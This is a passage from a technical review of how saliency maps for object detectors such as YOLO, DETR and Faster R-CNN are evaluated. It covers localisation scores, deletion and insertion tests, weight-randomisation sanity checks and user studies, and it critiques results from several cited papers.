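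Dreyer and colleagues found that some of YOLOv6's frisbee detections relied on channels that respond to dogs. When they painted the dog out of one picture, the detector no longer found the frisbee. When they set the dog channels to zero, the frisbee's raw score fell by about 6% in pictures with a dog and hardly changed in pictures without one. The second test had a smaller effect but is more specific, because it leaves the image unchanged.

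Removing "person" channels also hurt surfboard detections more than removing "surfboard" channels hurt person detections, probably because 97% of surfboards in the training data appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. An engineer could test DETR's oversized bicycle box the same way, by painting out the rider and checking whether the box shrinks to fit the bicycle.

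## Localisation scores and deletion tests: what they measure

Papers on detector saliency often treat a map that lies on the object as a good explanation, which tacitly assumes that the detector used only the object. *ODExAI* (Nguyen et al.) is open about this, and its definition of good localisation assumes that the object's region is critical to the model's decision. Heat outside the box is a mistake in the map if the detector used only the object, but if it also used the surroundings, that heat may be the most useful part of the map, as with the dog beside the frisbee.

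A high localisation score doesn't show that a map marks what the detector used, even if the detector does rely on the object. A detector might find a giraffe by its neck and ignore its legs, and a map that marked only the legs would still get a perfect localisation score.

### How far detectors depend on the background

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested the premise without saliency maps. They replaced the backgrounds in 1,079 single-object COCO images with photographs of other places, chosen to contain no detectable objects. The number of missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, 152% for D-FINE (another transformer detector), 159% for YOLO26, 184% for RF-DETR and 227% for Faster R-CNN.

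These are relative increases. A detector that missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a rise of 227%, so it could still find most of them. Pasting can also leave traces around an object's outline, but these are probably not the whole explanation, because Zlotnikov and colleagues report that detection also depended on the match between object and scene in unedited COCO photographs. The premise evidently fails for a fair number of detections, and we cannot identify them from a localisation score.

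Some researchers use nearly the same arithmetic to measure the model instead of the map. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) computes a ratio for image classifiers:

outside-inside ratio = average positive relevance per pixel outside the objects' boxes / average positive relevance per pixel inside them

A high ratio suggests that the classifier relies on the background. The paper found this reliance for "aeroplane" and especially "boat", although the classifier recognised both well. Dreyer and colleagues likewise used relevance outside the object to measure how much a detector depends on the object's surroundings.

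The two readings can give opposite impressions of the same map. Suppose a box covers 10% of the image and contains 40% of the heat. The energy-based pointing game gives 0.40, which looks poor. But pixels inside the box have on average six times as much heat as pixels outside, so the ratio of outside to inside heat per pixel is 0.17, which suggests that the model concentrates on the object.

Localisation scores should be interpreted the same way whichever method the result favours. Chen and colleagues calculate them only for correct detections, because the scores assume that the decision depends on the target object. This restriction does not guarantee that the assumption holds, since a detector can correctly identify a sink from the tap beside it. When their own method, Visual Precision Search, came second to ODAM on heat inside the box for rare LVIS categories (0.179 against 0.205), they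 suggested that other regions had influenced the detector. They may be right, but then ODAM's higher score does not count in its favour, and Visual Precision Search's first places on other datasets need the same caution.

### A marker outside the box

A hypothetical aeroplane detector has a confidence of 0.1 for a blank picture. A square marker just outside the aeroplane's box adds 0.6 to the confidence, and the aeroplane itself adds 0.2. A faithful map therefore puts 75% of its heat on the marker and 25% on the aeroplane. Multiplying this map by a Gaussian centred on the aeroplane leaves the aeroplane's heat unchanged but reduces the marker's heat to 1% of its original value.

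The table compares the two maps. To keep the arithmetic simple, the marker and the aeroplane are the same size, and the confidence changes linearly as each disappears or appears.

| | Faithful map | Gaussian-weighted map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Heat inside the box | 25% | 97% |
| Confidence after removing the brightest region | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
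| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The Gaussian-weighted map scores higher on both localisation metrics because it leaves out the marker, the main cause of the detection. An engineer who chose between the maps on these metrics would never learn about the marker. The faithful map scores better on both deletion and insertion.

The DETR that Yamauchi and colleagues trained with a square outside the box is close to this case, except that it needed both the square and the object. D-RISE marked only the square, while SSGrad-CAM++ marked almost the whole box. D-RISE did better on deletion (0.014 against 0.044), but SSGrad-CAM++ did better on insertion (0.796 against 0.680) because restoring the square alone did not bring back the detection. Deletion mainly tests whether a map marks something the detector needs, and insertion mainly tests whether it marks enough for a detection, so a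 map can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Well-placed maps and faithful maps

ODExAI evaluates G-CAME, D-RISE and D-CLOSE with both kinds of test, using two detectors and two datasets. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher is better.

| Detector and dataset (2025) | Method | Pointing game | Heat inside the box | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
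| YOLOX, COCO | G-CAME | 94.3% | 67.2% | 0.703 | 0.059 | 0.644 |
| | D-RISE | 86.6% | 18.5% | 0.812 | 0.043 | 0.769 |
| | D-CLOSE | 87.9% | 35.5% | 0.908 | 0.027 | 0.881 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | G-CAME | 96.1% | 70.1% | 0.718 | 0.169 | 0.549 |
| | D-RISE | 84.1% | 20.7% | 0.867 | 0.152 | 0.715 |
| | D-CLOSE | 88.5% | 36.1% | 0.912 | 0.049 | 0.863 |
| YOLOX, PASCAL VOC | G-CAME | 94.0% | 58.4% | 0.512 | 0.183 | 0.329 |
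| | D-RISE | 79.0% | 28.1% | 0.775 | 0.103 | 0.672 |
| | D-CLOSE | 81.5% | 29.2% | 0.804 | 0.128 | 0.676 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | G-CAME | 95.1% | 57.8% | 0.534 | 0.284 | 0.250 |
| | D-RISE | 80.1% | 29.9% | 0.783 | 0.206 | 0.577 |
| | D-CLOSE | 82.9% | 31.8% | 0.826 | 0.171 | 0.655 |

In all four settings, G-CAME ranks first on both localisation scores and last on faithfulness. This fits the thought experiment, since G-CAME places its heat with a Gaussian. It also fits the 2023 *G-CAME* paper, where D-RISE did better on the one measure of how much the detection depended on the marked pixels. The choice of target does not explain the result, because ODExAI describes its deletion and insertion tests as tracking the class probability, which is also what G-CAME explains.

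D-CLOSE beat D-RISE in every comparison on both localisation and the difference between insertion and deletion scores, so a map can be both better placed and more faithful than another. A high localisation score is still poor evidence that a map is faithful.

ODExAI and G-CAME share an author, Hung Truong Thanh Nguyen, who also worked on D-CLOSE. This makes G-CAME's last place more credible, because the result goes against the author's own method. The shared authorship is also a reason to be more cautious about D-CLOSE's first place.

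A more serious doubt is where some of ODExAI's numbers came from. Its insertion and deletion scores for D-RISE on Faster R-CNN match a table by Yamauchi and colleagues to three decimal places on both datasets. D-RISE uses random masks, so two separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree on all four scores. ODExAI's running times for YOLOX on COCO, 99 seconds for D-RISE and 70 for D-CLOSE, also match those in the D-CLOSE paper, even though ODExAI lists 2,000 masks for both methods and the D-CLOSE paper used 5,000 and 4,000 respectively.

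If ODExAI reused earlier figures, the methods were not tested on the same detections under the same settings, and the gap between 0.549 and 0.715 is unreliable. G-CAME would probably still come last, given the size of the gaps and the results in its own paper. Rerunning all three methods on one set of detections would make the scores comparable.

### Different detectors, different winners

ODAM beat D-RISE on FCOS in the paper that introduced ODAM. Chen and colleagues found that D-RISE beat ODAM on Grounding DINO, using up to five correct detections from each COCO class.

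| Method (Grounding DINO, COCO, correct detections, 2024) | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing game | Heat inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.146 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.211 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.129 |
| ODAM | 0.310 | 0.052 | 0.543 | 0.203 |
| D-HSIC | 0.378 | 0.044 | 0.733 | 0.186 |
| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 | 0.950 | 0.185 |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.546 | 0.038 | 0.989 | 0.205 |

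SSGrad-CAM++, the best of the established methods on Faster R-CNN, did worse here than ordinary Grad-CAM on three of the four measures. The two localisation scores also rank ODAM and D-RISE in opposite order, so which one is better localised depends on the score used. ODAM had slightly more of its heat inside the box, but its highest point was there only 54% of the time, against 95% for D-RISE. On 165 detections from rare LVIS categories, ODAM again scored higher on heat inside the box (0.205 to 0.146) and lower on the pointing game (0.61 to 0.97).

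ODAM trails D-RISE on both Grounding DINO and DETR. Chen and colleagues blame the Grounding DINO results on the mixing of text and image features, but DETR takes no text, so this mixing can't be the whole reason. The figures below come from Yamauchi and colleagues, who used 1,000 confident detections in each setting.

| Detector and dataset (2024) | D-RISE: insertion | D-RISE: deletion | ODAM: insertion | ODAM: deletion |
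|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, COCO | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.659 | 0.150 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.704 | 0.181 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.867 | 0.152 | 0.854 | 0.148 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 0.783 | 0.206 | 0.849 | 0.144 |

On Faster R-CNN, the two methods score nearly the same on COCO, and ODAM is clearly ahead on PASCAL VOC. Attention layers may explain part of the pattern, because the activation at one position in DETR or Grounding DINO may contain information from elsewhere in the image. ODAM would then highlight the position where the information ended up, which may not be where it came from.

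The ranking of masking methods can also change between detectors, although these methods use no gradients. Chen and colleagues also tested Florence-2, a model that outputs its boxes as text and gives no confidence scores. D-HSIC's pointing game score fell from 0.73 on Grounding DINO to 0.29 on Florence-2, while D-RISE's fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. For either family of methods, a ranking from one detector is therefore a weak guide to the ranking on another.

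The ranking of methods can change even on a single detector if the test tracks a different score. Yamauchi and colleagues repeated their comparison with DETR on COCO, using maps and tests that concerned only the box's position. ODAM then slightly beat D-RISE on both insertion (0.885 against 0.881) and deletion (0.383 against 0.397). On the combined score for box and class, ODAM had been 0.18 behind on insertion.

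### The score that makes the map and the score that grades it

The choice of which score to track in a deletion test matters most when a picture contains several objects of the same class. Andres and colleagues illustrate this with two people beside a robot arm. They removed the pixels that mattered most for detecting one person and tracked the highest "human" score anywhere in the picture. The score stayed high because the detector could still find the other person, so a good map would have done badly on the test.

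Their alternative, D-Deletion, counts only boxes of the right class that overlap the target enough. At each step it takes the following value, and the result is the area under the resulting curve:

highest confidence among boxes with the target's class and an IoU with the target above γ

Here γ is a fixed IoU threshold, and the value is 0 if no box qualifies. With γ at 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9 counts as 0.9. In a test that multiplies the two, as D-RISE's score does, it counts as 0.54. A map that marks the pixels responsible for the box's exact position scores better in the test that uses the product, because D-Deletion doesn't measure shifts that keep the box within the threshold.

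A test can also favour a method that makes its maps with the same score the test uses, as in the comparison on YOLOv3 by Petsiuk and colleagues. However, D-RISE does not directly optimise the test result, because its masks hide random halves of the image, while the tests remove or add pixels in order of saliency.

VX-CODE, the patch-by-patch method of Yamauchi and colleagues, is much closer to the test. It approximates the order of patches that maximises this sum:

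f(first patch) + f(first two patches) + … + f(all patches)

The function f is D-RISE's similarity score without objectness. Dividing the sum by the number of patches gives almost exactly the area under the insertion curve. VX-CODE's high insertion scores therefore show that its search works well, but they are little evidence that its explanations are better in any other sense.

VX-CODE also gets a separate patch order for each test. Yamauchi and colleagues obtain the insertion order by adding patches to a blank image, and the deletion order by removing patches from the full image. The other methods must use a single map for both tests. Yamauchi and colleagues defend their choice of score by pointing out that earlier studies used it too, and they leave designing a better one to future work. Sharing a score makes the comparison fairer for other masking methods, but not for gradient methods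 that target something else.

A test of faithfulness would be more convincing if none of the methods had used its score or its way of hiding pixels to make their maps.

### What replaces the missing pixels

The deletion score does not distinguish between two reasons a detector's confidence might fall when pixels turn black: the detector may have lost evidence, or the black patches may have disturbed it. Disturbance is possible because a half-deleted photograph looks unlike anything in the training data.

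Zlotnikov and colleagues designed their artificial backgrounds for another purpose, but the results suggest how large the second effect can be. They kept the objects in 4,952 COCO images and replaced everything else with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blotchy noise. Averaged over five detectors, the number of missed objects rose by 13% with plain colour, 20% with a gradient and 32% with noise. All three versions remove the same scenery, so the differences between them must come from what replaced it. YOLO26's average precision even rose by about 5% on plain colour.

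Research on classifiers suggests the same. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Three of their four ways of removing patches replaced them with black, white or the darkest value in each scan. The black and white values were outside the range of any real scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the network leave a patch out of its calculations, so nothing has to replace it.

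| Removal method (deletion, lower is better, 2026) | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients. With black patches, no method did much better than a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. A classifier with three classes and no useful evidence would give each class a probability of about one third, and all the scores in the first row are close to that. Black patches probably ruined the prediction almost immediately, regardless of the order.

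In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods however the test removed patches, and their order changed by less than the statistical uncertainty. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. The two methods' lead over a random order did change a great deal, from 0.01 with black patches to 0.18 with attention masking. A researcher who used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps contained useful information.

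The study tested one classifier, with 57% accuracy, on 116 scans, so the exact figures may not carry over to detectors. The remedy, attention masking, requires a network that processes the image as patches in attention layers, so it can't be applied directly to YOLOv8 or the usual Faster R-CNN. Poolpol and colleagues also mention an older benchmark for classifiers that retrains the model after removing the marked pixels, so that blank areas are no longer unfamiliar. Several methods did hardly better than a random order on that benchmark. But the retrained model may learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

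### An audit of pedestrian detections

Deletion scores can mislead even when the score and the fill stay the same, because some detections start from a higher confidence than others. Florez-Zela (2026) studied this in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, while testing whether D-RISE's explanations of YOLOv8s, the small version of YOLOv8, are equally faithful on PIE and JAAD, two datasets filmed from moving cars.

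The audit followed these steps:

1. Sample 6,000 annotated pedestrians at least 30 pixels tall from each dataset, and keep those that YOLOv8s detects with an IoU of at least 0.5. This left 4,386 in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD.
2. Divide each set into thirds by confidence before making any maps, and draw 100 detections from each third. This gives 300 per dataset.
3. Crop the image around each pedestrian to three times the width and height of the box.
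4. Make D-RISE maps of the crop with 2,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid, repeated with five sets of masks.
5. Turn the highest-ranked pixels black in 25 steps, and record the best product of IoU and confidence at each step.

The value before any deletion, f₀, measures how strongly YOLOv8s detects the pedestrian in the crop. The last column of the table is the average deletion score divided by the average f₀, which roughly shows how the curves would compare if they all started at 1.

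| Dataset and confidence (YOLOv8s, D-RISE, 2026) | f₀ | Deletion (lower is better) | Deletion / f₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

D-RISE gets its lowest (best) deletion scores on weak detections, probably because their deletion curves start lower. A curve that starts at 0.2 has less area under it than one that starts at 0.8, even if both fall to zero in the same way. The rank correlation between the deletion score and the starting height, f₀, was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Dividing the deletion score by f₀ removes most of the trend, which supports this explanation.

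Grouping detections by their full-image confidence does not solve the problem. Within the low-confidence third, this confidence had almost no correlation with the deletion score, while f₀ still had a correlation of 0.73 in PIE and 0.80 in JAAD. The crop evidently changes how strongly YOLOv8s responds, so a fair comparison has to use the response strength in the crop.

Florez-Zela therefore compared the datasets within five bands of f₀. In the three middle bands, from 0.2 to 0.8, PIE's deletion score was higher by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048, and all three gaps remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect sizes were 0.35 to 0.42, so a random PIE detection scored higher than a random detection from the other dataset about 70% of the time. The weakest and strongest bands showed no clear gap, though they contained fewer PIE detections.

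So detection strength alone does not explain the gap between the datasets. Florez-Zela takes the gap as evidence that D-RISE's faithfulness depends on the driving domain, and recommends checking explanations separately wherever the detector will operate. The recommendation is sound, but the gap may have another cause, which is that pedestrians in PIE may remain detectable after more pixels are deleted. If more of the body is visible, YOLOv8s can still recognise the legs after the head is deleted, and the deletion curve will fall slowly even for a perfect map. Deleting pixels in a random order would test this. If the random order also scored worse in PIE, differences between the images would account for at least part of the gap.

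The audit also tests EigenCAM, which maps the main pattern of variation in a layer's activations and does not target a particular detection. This second method does not settle the question, because its results varied too much for the gap between the datasets to be significant. The gap was 0.040 and 0.061 in the two upper middle bands, about the same as D-RISE's or larger. EigenCAM's deletion score also correlated with f₀ (0.74), so D-RISE is not the only method whose score depends on detection strength.

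D-RISE had a much better average deletion score than EigenCAM, at 0.112 against 0.350, but it had two advantages. It made its maps with the same score and black fill that the test used, and it targeted a single detection. In the breast MRI study, averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to that of a random deletion order. The lack of a target may be the main reason that a map without one scores badly.

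A plain rectangle would be harder to beat. The box fills about 11% of the crop, so if a map ranked every pixel in the box first, the test would remove the whole pedestrian early. If the response fell linearly to zero as the box disappeared, the deletion score would be 0.11 times f₀ with half of the crop removed, as the paper's text describes, or 0.19 times f₀ with 30% removed, the figure in its list of settings. D-RISE's averages were between 0.15 and 0.27 times f₀. A rectangle copied from the detector's own output might therefore match D-RISE on this test, although an engineer would learn nothing new about the detection from it.

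## Tests with randomised models and with people

A rectangle drawn around a pedestrian might do well in a deletion test even though it can't show what the network learned, since it would stay the same if someone replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test for saliency methods on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

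### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues test whether a method is sensitive to a network's weights by computing a map for the trained network, resetting the weights to random values and computing the map again for the same image and class. Everything the network learned is in its weights, so the second map should look very different. If it doesn't, the method is no use for debugging the network. They reset the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and in separate runs reset a single layer while leaving the others trained.

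In a related test, a second network trains on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, which teaches it nothing that helps with new images. If a method gives the same map for networks trained on correct and shuffled diagnoses, the method doesn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient with respect to the pixels but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps for the classifier Inception v3 hardly changed as the weights became random.

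Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. The two can look very similar. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. This pattern is the same across a uniform patch of sky but changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline appears in the map even when the filters are random.

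The results for integrated gradients were harder to judge. For each pixel, this method averages the gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the original photograph, then multiplies the average by the pixel's value. The table shows three pixels of a hypothetical bird photograph.

| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient, trained | Map value, trained | Average gradient, random | Map value, random |
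|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White feather | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −1.5 | −1.35 |
| Grey feather | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Black background | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If software displays absolute values, the two maps look much alike, with a bright bird on a black background. With the signs included, the pixels rank in exactly the opposite order. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar mismatch between appearance and ranking on Inception v3. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the bird's structure remained visible. Someone who looked only at the pictures could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a real explanation.

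### Three detectors and four methods

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO. They explained class scores and box edges with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. They randomised a growing share of the weights, starting from the last layers, and examined the maps for 15 images.

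They then gave each combination of detector and method a visual score. A combination gains one point for each of these statements that holds for the fully randomised network, and loses one for each that doesn't:

- The map does not look like the output of an edge detector.
- It does not highlight only the object being explained.
- It highlights more than one object.
- Its texture differs from that of the original map.
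- It has no artefacts, such as a checkerboard.
- Its range of values, before rescaling, differs from the original range.

A combination gets an extra point if at least one statement holds, so the highest possible score is 7.

| Detector (COCO, 2023) | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
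| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

SSD512 lost points because its maps still resembled edge detection after randomisation, and Faster R-CNN lost points because of artefacts. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, and that newer detectors seem easier to explain.

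The scores fit the first conclusion, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Guided backpropagation differs from a plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. So on that detector they were testing plain gradients, which had already passed this kind of test on classifiers. This doesn't explain the whole result, because integrated gradients also scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0. Three detectors are too few to show that newer ones are easier to explain.

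The paper also contradicts itself about the results. In the discussion, all the methods pass because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the measured similarity had changed, but in the figure captions Faster R-CNN fails. The scoring rule allows both verdicts because one favourable statement out of six is enough for a pass. A score of 1 means that three statements held and three did not.

The disagreement comes largely from a checkerboard pattern in the Faster R-CNN maps. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the change in each map with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and equals 1 if they are identical. With guided backpropagation, the checkerboard kept the SSIM high even though the centre of the pattern had moved to another part of the image.

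The architecture probably produces this pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, found grid-like patterns in their own Faster R-CNN maps and traced them to the pooling step that divides the features under each proposal into 7 × 7 cells. The detector makes this division whether its weights are trained or random. If the checkerboard also comes from this step, it doesn't explain why Faster R-CNN detected a person, but the rest of the map may still depend on what the detector learned.

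Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test on only one detector, an SSD with a VGG16 backbone, using a dataset of marine debris. They trained a second copy on random labels and displaced boxes until it reached an average precision of 80% on its training images. None of the methods failed, though for some objects only the texture and intensity of the map changed. The paper's conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests is unfounded, because they never ran the label test on that detector.

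### What a pass is worth

The papers on the main detector methods include weight-randomisation tests but no measurements from them. Petsiuk and colleagues say only that randomising the weights made D-RISE's maps unintelligible. *G-CAME* shows pictures for five layers of YOLOX, randomised both cumulatively and one at a time. Zhao and Chan show ODAM maps for "person" detections before and after randomisation, and Yamauchi and colleagues show one example for VX-CODE on DETR.

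D-RISE was almost certain to pass the randomisation test, because a randomised network returns boxes unrelated to the target. The mask weights are then arbitrary, and the map is mostly speckle.

In ODAM's check, the randomised detector made completely wrong predictions, so the maps from before and after randomisation explain different detections. A method that only coloured in the predicted box would also pass.

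The randomisation test only partly affects G-CAME's Gaussian. On YOLOX, the Gaussian is centred on the cell that predicted the box, whatever the weights are, so it doesn't move if the test keeps the same target cell. The feature maps and the Gaussian's width can change, so the pictures will look different, but the map's position does not come from anything the detector learned about the object.

Randomising only part of a detector can be more informative than randomising all of it. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tested both on a detector with a convolutional backbone and a transformer decoder. The maps were meaningless when the whole network was random. When only the decoder was random, they were very noisy but still had some highlights on relevant objects. The paper presents this as evidence that the maps depend on the decoder,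 which seems right. But the remaining highlights suggest that the trained backbone's features can produce some of the heat on objects without a trained decoder.

Even a clear pass on the randomisation test proves only that the map depends on the model's weights. Grad-CAM passed on classifiers and would probably pass on YOLOv3, even though its maps for YOLOv3 can't separate two people.

A failure is not always conclusive either. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a version of the test by Yona and Greenfeld that combines images so that they contain several objects or parts of objects. Guided backpropagation passed that version. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers, still uses weight randomisation, but only as a complementary diagnostic, because of published shortcomings of randomising from the top layers down. It calls the variant whose maps after randomisation are least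 similar to the originals the "best" one. Low similarity is a poor basis for choosing among methods that have already passed, since a method that drew fresh random noise every time would score best.

### Which map people prefer

People can also judge saliency maps, but studies of this kind measure different things, such as whether people like a map or whether they can tell which object it refers to. Neither measure shows that the map helps anyone predict what the detector will do or repair the detector.

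Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether people preferred D-RISE maps for YOLOv3 (55.3% average precision on COCO) or for the less accurate YOLOv3-Tiny (33.1%). They chose 242 objects that both detectors had found correctly, so participants could not tell from the detections which model was better. For each object, five of the 32 participants, who were recruited online, saw the maps for both detectors and rated which explanation was better. Participants preferred the YOLOv3 map in 50.2% of responses and the YOLOv3-Tiny map in 27.4%.

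Zhao and Chan repeated this with ODAM and two versions of FCOS that were closer in accuracy, at 36.6% and 42.3%. People chose the more accurate version in 38.2% of responses and the less accurate one in 28.6%. Among responses that stated a preference, about 65% favoured the more accurate detector with D-RISE and 57% with ODAM. The studies used different detectors and accuracy gaps, so this difference does not show that D-RISE is the better method. Both results suggest that more accurate detectors tend to produce maps that people find more convincing, even when the detections are equally correct.

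In a separate study, Zhao and Chan asked 40 people to rank maps of the same detection from four explanation methods by how reasonable an insight each gave into how the detector found the object. The study covered 120 correctly detected COCO objects, with ten responses for each. ODAM came first in 53.8% of trials, D-RISE in 35.1%, Grad-CAM++ in 7.3% and Grad-CAM in 3.9%. D-RISE came last in 17.9% of trials, compared with 1.9% for ODAM.

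The participants could not see what the detector had used, so they had to judge the maps by how they themselves would recognise the object, which favours maps that look right. YOLOv3's false hydrant detection, for example, depended on a blue dot. A map highlighting the dot would be correct but look odd, while a map highlighting a real hydrant's cap would look sensible even if the detector had not used the cap. Both teams also used only correct detections, for which a compact map in the middle of the object nearly always seems reasonable. D-RISE's background speckle may have lost it votes whether or not its maps ranked the important regions correctly.

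Liu and colleagues tested whether saliency maps that resemble human attention are also more faithful to the detector. They recorded the eye movements of people searching for vehicles in two sets of 160 driving photographs, with 49 people for one set and 27 for the other, and compared where people looked with gradient maps from YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. Maps that more closely resembled human attention tended to have slightly better insertion scores, but the correlation was only 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, so resemblance accounted for at most 3% of the variation in those scores. Deletion scores had no significant correlation with resemblance to human attention.

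The recorded human attention scored higher than the gradient maps on insertion in most cases, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detectors use similar information, which existing methods fail to capture. Another possible explanation is that people looked at the vehicles, and that insertion favours any map that reveals whole vehicles early.

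They then trained a saliency method to imitate human attention by adjusting eight parameters. For the detectors, its maps were closer to human attention and generally scored better on faithfulness too, so the two aims need not conflict. But a map trained to imitate human attention will tend to seem plausible, so its plausibility is no longer evidence that the detector works as a person would.

### Telling which object a map refers to

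Identification is easier to test because it has a right answer. Zhao and Chan showed people heat maps for detections in crowded photographs from the CrowdHuman dataset and asked them to draw a box around the person they thought the detector had found. For each method, ten people judged 15 images each and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Someone who did not know which method had produced each map then checked the boxes.

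| Method (FCOS, CrowdHuman, 2023) | Correct person identified | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.2% | 1.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.8% | 1.5 |
| D-RISE | 60.7% | 2.4 |
| ODAM | 94.0% | 4.6 |
| ODAM after ODAM-Train | 94.7% | 4.8 |

ODAM's lead over D-RISE is much larger here than in the preference study, and harder to attribute to personal taste. The extra training barely changed accuracy (0.7 points is one image out of 150) but slightly raised confidence.

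D-RISE's result is surprisingly good, given that its maps almost always failed the pointing game on the same dataset and detector. People may have used the overall shape of the bright area, which the pointing game ignores. The user study also used different samples, which may have been easier. Either way, the pointing game seems to understate how much a person can read from a D-RISE map.

People's ability to identify the right person from a map is still weak evidence that the map is faithful to the detector. A map that copied the detector's box would let almost everyone find the right person without showing what the detector had used to recognise them.

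### Finding and fixing errors

A test of usefulness has to give people a task they could fail. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such a test for image classifiers. Participants studied a few examples of a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict its output for new images. While studying the examples, some saw explanations, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that marked visually conspicuous regions without reference to the classifier. People shown these control maps predicted the classifier's output less accurately than people shown no explanation. A bad map can therefore do harm, and a preference study would not reveal this if people happened to like the map.

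Comparable tests for detectors are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*. They displayed LayerCAM maps for YOLO detectors in an augmented-reality headset, overlaying them on the real objects around the user. Six people with machine-learning experience tried the system first. Another 16 compared it with the usual heat maps on recorded images while inspecting detectors that sometimes failed to recognise cans of beans or salt.

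Thirteen of the 16 participants preferred augmented reality, although it took more mental effort. Trust did not differ significantly between the two displays. Stanescu and colleagues did not measure how many faults people found or whether their explanations were right. Both displays also included heat maps, so the comparison can't show whether the maps helped.

The participants' comments are still informative. One thought that the detector confused dog food with beans because of the writing on the label, and another that it recognised salt by the round shape of the container. Both are guesses, but a user wearing the headset can easily test them by covering the label or turning the can and watching what the detector does. The participant who commented on the dog food also trusted the detector less after discovering more problems. A study that measured only trust would record this as a bad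 outcome, even though it is useful to someone looking for faults.

*VISLIX* helps experts look for errors without using saliency maps. It groups missed and false detections that look alike, describes each group in words and lets the expert test a suspected cause on further images. It also shows how to use the findings in further training to make a detector more robust. *VISLIX* argues that saliency maps need expert interpretation, invite confirmation bias and do not scale to large numbers of images. An engineer could still use them to examine individual detections within a group.

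Researchers could run a direct test using the planted dots from the D-RISE paper. They could give engineers a detector with a hidden dependence on such a dot, then show one group only the boxes, another the boxes with saliency maps, and a third the boxes with plain blobs drawn inside. They could record how many engineers in each group found the dot and how long it took. If the blobs worked as well as the maps, the maps' content would not have helped the engineers find the dot.

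*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether saliency maps could identify a classifier's individual errors better than its confidence could. The maps changed from one hospital to another but did not identify the errors. For the convolutional network, the relation between a plausible map and a correct answer reversed between hospitals.

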